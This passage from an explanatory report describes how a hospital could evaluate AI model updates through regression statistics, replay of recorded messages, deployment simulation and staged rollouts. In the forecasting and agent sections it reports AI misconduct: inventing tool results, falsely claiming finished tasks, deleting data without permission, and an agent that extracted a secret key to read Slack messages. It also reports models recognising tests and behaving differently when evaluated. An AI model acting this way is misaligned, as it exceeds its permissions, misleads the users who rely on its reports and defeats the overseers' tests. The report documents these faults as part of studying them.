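In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, the most thorough measurement so far, Xu and Wu (2026) studied three upgrades among OpenAI's commercial models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. They tested each model on 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 instructions with checkable conditions, all from public tests. Each model answered each of these 900 items 50 times, giving 135,000 responses. Xu and Wu changed only the model's name in the settings, as a customer who simply switched versions would.

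For each item and upgrade, Xu and Wu counted the right and wrong answers from the old model and from the new one. Fisher's exact test uses these four counts to calculate the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the version had no effect on the answers. A 5% cut-off alone could flag as many as 25 of 500 unchanged items by chance, so they controlled the false discovery rate, tightening the cut-off so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged items would be false alarms.

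They also required a change of at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 correct runs out of 50 to 30 is 30 points, which is large enough to count, but a fall from 45 to 40 is only 10. Items that passed both tests counted as reliably better or worse. If the plausible range of the change lay entirely between a 20-point fall and a 20-point rise, the item counted as practically equivalent. The rest were inconclusive.

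As a check on the whole procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each item, dealt them at random into two piles of 50, and repeated the analysis as if the piles came from two versions. They did this 1,000 times. Any "reliable change" in the shuffled data would have to be a false alarm, and in every combination of upgrade and test set, at least 95% of the shuffles produced none. The real data gave these results:

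| Upgrade | Test set | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
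| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine rows, but between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items in those rows became reliably worse. A release gate based only on the average would have passed all six. A lower average can also hide improvements. On instructions, Sol scored 2 points lower than GPT-5.4, but 10.7% of the items improved, and a deployer whose work resembled those items would have been worse off refusing the upgrade.

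Xu and Wu also tested how much a deployer would learn from a single run by picking one answer per item from each model at random. Across the nine rows, 202 results were reliably worse, but the single answers changed from right to wrong in only 87 of them. The single answers also changed from right to wrong in 88 cases that were not reliably worse.

These percentages do not predict what the hospital would see. Xu and Wu deliberately chose test sets on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because items that every model always gets right reveal little. On easier work, the share of changed items would probably be smaller. They also studied only one company's models, and up to a quarter of the items in a single row remained inconclusive even after 50 runs. Still, gains and losses occurred together in all nine rows, as they did in the earlier work on much weaker models.

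### Strict and loose scoring

Whether an update passes can also depend on how the scoring program treats small formatting faults. The instruction items in Xu and Wu's study have two official scoring rules. The strict rule scores the response exactly as written, and the loose rule scores it again after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so almost all of the regression was in following the required form exactly.

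Both scores would be useful to the hospital. Its records software rejects a draft with a stray heading, so the strict score predicts how many drafts will fail to file. A nurse reading the reply on a screen would not care about the heading. If only the strict score falls, the hospital may be able to fix the fault itself, with a clearer instruction or a small program that cleans up the output. If both fall, the fault probably goes beyond formatting, and the developer may have to fix it.

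The software company Verint ran into both kinds of format problem when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) that two candidate models could not keep to the XML format the service requires, and the company dropped them. A third, Qwen3-32B, had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to its instructions. It later became the main replacement.

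### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the old version labels 95% of urgent messages correctly and the new one 93%. That is 20 more missed emergencies in every 1,000, and the hospital would want to know. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for such comparisons. The uncertainty in a pass rate p measured on n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the squared standard errors of the two versions add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of runs for each version:

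n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 95% to 93%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 runs, which agrees with Commey's rule of thumb of 400 to 600 cases for a 5-point difference. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes more than 8,000 runs.

The formula assumes independent runs, so the hospital cannot reach 2,200 by running 220 messages ten times each. Ten runs of one message say a lot about that message and little about the messages that the suite leaves out. In Miller's analysis, part of the uncertainty comes from which messages are in the sample and part from the model's variation on each message, and repeats reduce only the second part:

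variance of the average = (variance between messages + variance between runs / K) / number of messages

Here K is the number of runs per message. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, repeating the runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance. By that example, 220 messages run ten times each would be worth about 550 independent runs. Paraphrases of one message cause the same problem, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring such links made the standard error look a third of its true size.

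Xu and Wu were right to use 50 repeats, because they wanted to find out whether particular items had become worse. The hospital should run a few critical messages many times, and also run many different messages once or a few times each to estimate a general pass rate.

Running both versions on the same messages makes the comparison more precise, because each message's difficulty then affects both scores. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, the number of messages needed falls from 2,200 to about 1,100 under Miller's formula for paired comparisons, with each message run through both versions.

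### What a run without failures proves

Some requirements allow no failures at all, such as the ban on disclosing test results. If a candidate's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean runs, and a bound of one in 1,000 takes 3,000. The approximation is too rough for very small samples, which need the exact formula. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt at most five times, and a prompt that passes all five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time.

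A requirement of "zero violations" therefore means little unless it also states the number of runs. The hospital could write "no disclosure in 300 different attempts", and both parties would know that passing rules out a failure rate above roughly 1% on attempts of that kind.

Thresholds such as 95% have a similar weakness on small suites. Suppose the hospital tests 100 messages and passes any version that gets at least 95 right. A version with a true accuracy of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 97% would fail about 8% of the time. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set thresholds under such uncertainty. One option is to pass the update if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, block it if the whole interval lies below, and send it for more testing or clinical review if the interval contains the threshold.

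If the hospital accepted every update that showed no statistically significant decline, a tiny test suite would let nearly everything through, because it could hardly ever detect a decline. Verint instead required candidates to show that they were no less accurate than the old model. It dropped three because the data left open the possibility that they were less accurate, even though two of them had scored slightly higher on average.

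### Can most deployers afford this?

Few deployers seem to test at close to this level. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes in which open-source applications moved away from a retired model. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added any test code. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the old model had shut down. Many of these projects are probably small or abandoned, and companies may test in private. The figures therefore do not describe hospitals, but they suggest that a procedure with thousands of graded runs is far from normal practice.

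Grading is usually the largest cost. Comparing two versions on 2,200 messages each produces 4,400 answers. At the rough prices Commey gives, grading them would cost at least $4,400 with human graders and between $44 and $220 with a language model. Urgency labels cost almost nothing to grade, because a program can compare them with the right answer. The hospital can therefore test the labels on thousands of messages and have its nurses grade a smaller sample of drafted replies.

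Automatic graders make mistakes, so Verint measured how often. Three people graded 146 answers without seeing the automatic scores. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 90% of the right answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. Casey and colleagues included these error rates when comparing models, which made the estimated uncertainty larger but more realistic. The company's 51 questions and 200 from a public set were enough to choose between models, but not to detect a fall of 2 points, because the 90% interval for one of the models it selected ran from 0.2 to 10.1 points better than the old model on the company's own questions.

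A deployer can also stop testing once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling only the items whose results are still uncertain. In an evaluation with 2,000 planned trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of them across nine settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions. Stopping whenever the results look good would be a mistake, because every extra look is another chance of a false alarm. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) deals with this through group sequential testing, in which the tester examines the results in batches and applies a stricter cut-off at each look. When time is short, the method in *CASPER* (2026) starts with the groups most likely to have regressed. A deployer without a statistician can use the Python library presented in *evalci* (2026), which calculates sample sizes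 and corrects for related cases.

Hospitals can share much of the remaining work. Tests for privacy, hidden instructions and common emergencies would be largely the same everywhere, so a hospital association could maintain one private suite and run it once for all its members. Badagi and colleagues recommend such shared infrastructure within a company for the same reason. A shared suite would be harder to keep secret, and each hospital would still have to test its own guidelines, opening hours and file formats.

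Detecting rare, serious failures still takes many test messages, even with pooling and early stopping. Pilditch's method is deliberately more conservative as the measured rate approaches zero, because a few rare events then matter most. If a two-doctor practice can test only 50 messages of its own and all of them pass, the failure rate is probably below 6%. Fifty messages are enough to catch an update that breaks the format or ruins a common task, but a perfect result on them doesn't justify letting the assistant sort emergencies without a nurse reading every message.

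## Trying a candidate update on recorded real use

The hospital's regression suite covers only the problems that its staff have seen or imagined. Patients write about many other things. The hospital has thousands of their messages on file, so it can run a replay test on a sample and examine the friendlier model's replies before any patient receives one.

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a large trial of this idea, which they call deployment simulation. Because they work at OpenAI, they could use real ChatGPT conversations and later compare their forecasts with what the released models did.

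### From old conversations to a forecast

The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest, including the current version's reply.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
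4. The researchers add any such faults to their list and freeze the graders, which are instructions that tell another language model how to recognise each fault.
5. The share of replies with a given fault becomes the forecast of its rate after release.
6. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new version and compare the two rates.

The audit in step 3 is meant to catch surprises like the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. Freezing the graders keeps the final comparison fair, because if they changed after the forecast, nobody could tell whether a different rate came from the model or the graders.

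The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's next recorded message responded to the old reply. Simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so the researchers had three updates to forecast. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

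Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. Williams and colleagues registered them before the model's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after making the simulation more realistic. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results they would use to check the forecasts. They made the forecasts for the two earlier updates retrospectively.

### Were the forecasts right?

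The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three updates gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had produced extremist content in that test and the scores therefore showed no change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

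OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and update, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But repeating the old rates would probably have produced a high correlation too, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others in every version.

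Williams and colleagues therefore also compared the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change. Their score depended on how probable each forecast made the counts that they later observed. For GPT-5.4 the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the study did not support their main hypothesis. A few categories show why (rates per 100,000 replies):

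| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

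The forecast for tool results was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. The worst failure was in the last row, calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Compared with the GPT-5.2 rate, the forecast implied that this fault would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

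The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues rightly argue that large changes matter most for a release decision. Before release, though, a developer who sees an alarming forecast cannot tell whether it is for one of the rates that will change a lot.

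In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation also estimated the GPT-5.4 rates better than the difficult prompts did. But the researchers found and corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, and they do not count the comparison as confirmation.

There is less evidence that the method finds new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before that release. But this is a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. OpenAI says the method can't detect faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, even finding no faults in 200,000 replies would be compatible with a rate of three in 200,000.

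### Unrealistic conditions and changed inputs

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people write different things to the new version. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 twice, on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and on conversations from its own. The total error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old inputs / simulated rate on new inputs) × (simulated rate on new inputs / real rate)

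The first ratio measures the effect of changed inputs, since it compares two rates from the same model and simulation. The second measures how unrealistic the simulation is, since it compares rates for inputs from the same period. Suppose a candidate shows a fault 12 times per 100,000 replies on old conversations and 15 times on new ones, and the real rate is 30. The ratios are 12/15 = 0.8 and 15/30 = 0.5, so the forecast is 0.4 times the real rate. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the errors partly cancel, which makes the forecasting method look more accurate than it is.

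The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the simulation. If its conditions had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

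They warn, however, against assuming that inputs will always matter so little. The GPT-5 releases were similar to one another, whereas a new tool or a much more capable model might change what people ask for. The weekly rates of many faults also varied more while a single version was in service than they did between neighbouring versions, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. Recent conversations are therefore probably the best guide, but a hospital that replayed only July's messages would learn little about how an update would behave during flu season.

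OpenAI now reduces simulation error by comparing two simulations. For the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it ran both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same GPT-5.5 conversations, so that flaws affecting both simulations would largely cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful mental-health replies would fall by about as much.

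Checking such forecasts after release has proved difficult. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its simulation so much that it could not compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. A deployer that relies on a developer's forecasts should ask to see how accurate the previous ones were.

### Business customers were outside the study

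The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to reach the models. The hospital's assistant uses such an API, so the study contains no messages like the ones it handles.

A second gap is in which faults the method forecasts. Forecasts of harassment or false claims about finished work are useful to the hospital, but none of the 20 categories covers a missed emergency or a draft that the records software rejects. OpenAI points out that the method could measure any property of the replies, but someone, most obviously the hospital, would have to write graders for the hospital's requirements and run them on its traffic.

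### How a hospital can replay its own messages

The hospital needs to have saved each request in full, with the patient's message, the instructions, the guideline passages the search retrieved and the model's settings. If it saved only the message, the replay would use today's guidelines, and the hospital could mistake the effect of a changed guideline for an effect of the model update.

The hospital should then run both versions on the same requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Rerunning the old version also checks the replay itself. If the old version labelled 5% of messages urgent in real use but only 3% in the replay, something in the test differs from the real service, and the hospital should find out what before it judges the candidate.

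Comparing the labels takes little of the nurses' time because they need to judge only the messages on which the versions disagree. Suppose the hospital replays 2,000 messages, each labelled urgent or routine, and the versions disagree on 60. Exactly one version is right about each of the 60, and the nurses decide which label is correct without knowing which version gave it. If they side with the candidate 35 times and with the old version 25 times, the candidate is ahead by 10 but has 25 regressions to examine. This method misses messages that both versions get wrong, which is one reason to keep the regression suite.

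As in its regression suite, the hospital should include extra emergencies, but to forecast a rate it then has to correct for having done so:

expected error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of real messages × error rate in the group)

If one message in 200 is an emergency, the hospital might replay 500 emergencies and 500 other messages. A candidate that mislabels 4% of the emergencies and 1% of the other messages has an error rate of 2.5% in the test. In real use, the expected rate is 0.005 × 4% + 0.995 × 1%, or about 1%. Emergencies are so rare that their 4% error rate barely affects this average. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a future way to estimate rare faults.

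Drafted replies take more work to evaluate, because a nurse's old corrections show what was wrong with the old draft and somebody still has to read the new one. Replay also cannot show how people will react to the new version. Patients may tell a warmer assistant more, and nurses may check its pleasant drafts less carefully.

Williams and colleagues did not test replay by deployers, so the hospital can't infer much from their error rates about how well its own forecasts would work. It can find out as they did, by writing down the forecast, keeping the grading rules fixed, and comparing the forecast with the real results after each update.

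### Consent and privacy

Patients wrote their messages to get medical help. Before using them to test a candidate update, the hospital has to confirm that privacy law and its own promises to patients allow this, and find out whether it needs their consent. It also has to check the developer's terms, because early access to a candidate may come with weaker data protection than the live service.

OpenAI's rules for its own analysis of ChatGPT conversations are one precedent. The company analysed conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account details and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons.

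Asking users for permission and removing identifying details can both affect the results. People who refuse permission may write about different things, so a forecast based on everyone else may not apply to them. Removing identifying details changes the input, and OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this had led its graders to flag fabricated facts where there were none, possibly more often for one model than for the other.

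Software that deletes ages would be the worst case for the hospital. A fever is an emergency in a six-week-old baby but usually not in a healthy adult, so without the age nobody could tell which label was right. Replacing a name with an invented one does less damage. Where the law and the contract allow it, the hospital could also replay unaltered messages in the same protected system that handles them for care, and export only the totals.

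### Public conversations as a substitute

A new deployer has no records to replay, and an outside auditor cannot see other deployers' records. Both could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated fault rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years out of date, but not reliable enough to decide a close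 case.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agent-like work, including lying about tools and promising to continue a task in the background, as in the other categories.

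That ratio deserves some caution. Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of only 3.6 across all eight categories of misconduct, six of which are the agent-like ones, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The agent-like categories were still significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events. This is probably because WildChat contains little agent-like work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

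OpenAI's graders can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but the hospital, like most outside testers, cannot. A confident answer looks the same whether or not that reasoning expressed doubt, and without the chain of thought, the average error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. For misconduct, it rose only from 3.6 to 4.0.

A deployer can also use public conversations to compare developers, whose private data nobody can pool. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's test based on invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that WildChat detects serious misconduct or that both tests mostly measure general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured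 OpenAI's models. The hospital could use such a ranking to shortlist models, but WildChat has no clinic guidelines or required formats and cannot replace messages from the hospital's own patients.

### Replaying the work of an agent

An agent is a model that takes actions by calling tools that search, edit files or send requests. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant book appointments. In a replay, the slot that was free when the patient wrote may since have been taken, so the candidate faces a different problem from the old version. If the hospital connects the candidate to the live calendar, the candidate will make real bookings during the test.

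Coding agents are harder still, because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on earlier ones. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator, a second language model that makes up the result each call would have returned. They gave it four aids:

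- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees whose code they could recover. To measure realism, they showed another language model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones.

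Later releases provide a partial check on the forecasts. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that severe misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of its employees' real use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks with the next model, Astra. Astra received 34 flags for severe misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, although Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI cautions that these results do not directly measure the risk in customers' use, which differs from its employees' work.

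The hospital could do this on a small scale by saving every tool result with the original message and restoring a copy of that day's calendar. This works well while the candidate makes the same calls as the old version. If the candidate makes a call the old version never made, such as one for a list of the patient's medicines, the simulator has to make up the result, so the replay becomes less reliable where the two versions differ most.

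### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. To assess this risk, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of items from conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The hospital therefore has good reason to base its test cases on real messages wherever it can.

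The results for agents are less reassuring. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last comparison is not exact because the original sessions came from several models. When OpenAI repeated its count without the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That check cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but did not write it down. The problem may also be growing. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

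A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Both happen in real sessions too, so some suspicion is normal and does not prove that a simulation is poor. The hospital can at least remove the clues it adds itself, such as a patient called "Test Patient" or a calendar with no other appointments.

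## Releasing an update in stages and taking it back

Because a replay test cannot show how patients and nurses will react to the friendlier model, the hospital has to use it on real messages while the old version is still available. Software companies have long released ordinary programs this way, and their methods also work for models, with some complications.

### From hidden running to full release

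The hospital can begin with shadow running, in which its software sends each incoming message to both the old and new versions, shows the nurse only the old version's draft, and stores the new version's draft for comparison. Unlike a replay, this uses today's messages and guidelines, and it shows whether the new version is too slow at busy times. The hospital pays to process every message twice. As in a replay, the new version must have no access to the real appointment calendar.

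The next step, called a canary release, is to send a small share of messages, perhaps 1%, to the new version and let nurses use its drafts. This limits how many patients a bad update reaches and gives the hospital its first evidence of how people respond.

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, gives better evidence of what the update changes. The hospital randomly assigns nurses to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same weeks. A flu season then affects both groups about equally, so a large difference in missed emergencies or response times probably comes from the update. Randomly assigning individual messages would be easier, but a nurse who received drafts from both versions could not get used to either. Because one nurse's messages are not independent of one another, assigning by nurse requires more messages than assigning by message.

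If the results are good, the hospital widens the release in steps, for example from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. It should decide beforehand how long each step will last and which results would stop the release.

Who can run these methods depends on how the developer names its versions. If the developer offers both versions under separate names and keeps both running, the hospital can run all four methods itself, because its software chooses which name to use in each request. If the developer replaces the model behind a single name, only the developer can stage the release, and the hospital can't tell which patients' requests the new version handled unless each response carries a version identifier. Microsoft schedules some automatic upgrades region by region on its cloud service for US government customers. That limits the damage a bad upgrade can do across Microsoft's customers as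 a whole, but a hospital that uses a single region would probably switch to the new version all at once.

### What 1% of the traffic can reveal

Suppose a large hospital group handles 200,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 2,000, to the new version. With the old version, 0.5% of requests lead to a severe error, so the group expects 10 severe errors a day in a sample of that size. The actual number will vary by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events:

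P(k errors) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number. If the group sets an alarm at 17 errors, adding up the probabilities for 17 or more gives:

- 2.7% when λ = 10, so the alarm sounds falsely about once in 37 days
- 78% when λ = 20, so the alarm catches a doubled error rate on the first day about four times in five

If the error rate stays doubled, the chance of an alarm within two days is 95%. An alarm set at 15 severe errors a day would catch 90% of doublings on the first day, but it would also go off on 8% of days when the rate had not changed. At 1% of traffic, a doubled rate causes about 10 extra severe errors a day, compared with 1,000 after a full release.

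The alarm is much worse at detecting smaller changes. If the error rate rises by half, to 15 a day, the alarm sounds on only 34% of days. At 10% of traffic, the group would expect 100 errors a day. An alarm set at 120 would detect the same proportional rise on about 99% of days and would sound falsely on about 3% of days. The 1% step is therefore mainly a check for disasters, and the group needs the wider steps to find moderate harm.

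These figures also assume that the old version would still average 10 errors a day. If flu season raises its error rate to 0.7%, the expected number becomes 14, and an alarm at 17 would sound on 24% of days even if the update changed nothing. The group can avoid this by comparing the new version with the old one on the same day.

The group must also notice the errors on the day they happen. If nurses recognise only half of them, the expected number of recognised errors falls to 5. An alarm set at 10 then gives false alarms about as often as before, but catches a doubling in errors only 54% of the time.

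Rare failures may not appear while an update receives only a small share of traffic. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would happen about twice a day at full traffic, but only once in 50 days at 1%. By the 3/n rule, even if a particular failure doesn't appear in a week of 14,000 requests, its rate could still be as high as about one in 4,700, or 43 failures a day after full release.

More traffic does not make slow harms appear sooner. A patient whose symptom the assistant wrongly called routine may not return for weeks, and nurses may take months to become careless about checking its pleasant drafts. Some harms also look like success at first, as when OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a small trial with users. The hospital should therefore keep some clinics on the old version for longer than the alarm alone would require, and follow the patients in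 both groups.

A hospital with 2,000 messages a day can't use a 1% step in the same way, because the new version would handle only 20 messages a day and, at the same error rate, make one severe error every ten days. The hospital would do better to start with a whole clinic and have a nurse read every message there before looking at the assistant's label.

### Users who have learned the old version's mistakes

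A more accurate update can make people and the system less accurate as a team. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will be readmitted. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust its predictions for them.

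To test the idea, they paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer and earn nothing. Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%, so a worker who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

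Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now misjudged only part of the group of objects it had misjudged before, such as the small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly. They did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

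Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. If the old version handles 900 of 1,000 messages correctly and the new one mishandles 60 of those 900, the score is 840/900, or about 0.93. The negative flip rate divides the 60 new errors by all 1,000 messages, which gives 0.06.

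The researchers also calculated scores for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each model on 200 examples and then trained a replacement on 5,000. Every replacement was better overall, but the average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the replacement got 60% of the cases wrong that the first model had got right. A model trained on only 200 examples is probably right partly by luck, so an update to a well-trained model should usually score higher.

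A developer can improve compatibility by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

In this formula, λ sets how heavily training penalises new errors. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The hospital can't retrain a hosted model, but it can calculate the score from its regression suite and replay test, then ask the developer to consider it.

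The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a hospital. Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at judging the objects, whereas nurses can recognise many wrong labels. But nurses have had months to form habits, while the players had 75 rounds. The hospital should show nurses examples of the new errors before their clinic switches. It should also judge a randomised comparison by the replies nurses send, because better drafts may not lead to better replies.

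### How long a pinned version lasts

All this depends on the old version remaining available. Anthropic retires old models because keeping them open to the public is costly and complex, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The table compares the published retirement terms of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's cloud service with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The Google terms date from the first half of 2026, and the last column also reflects what Google did that autumn.

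| Service | Notice before retirement | What then happens to requests for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; possibly 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
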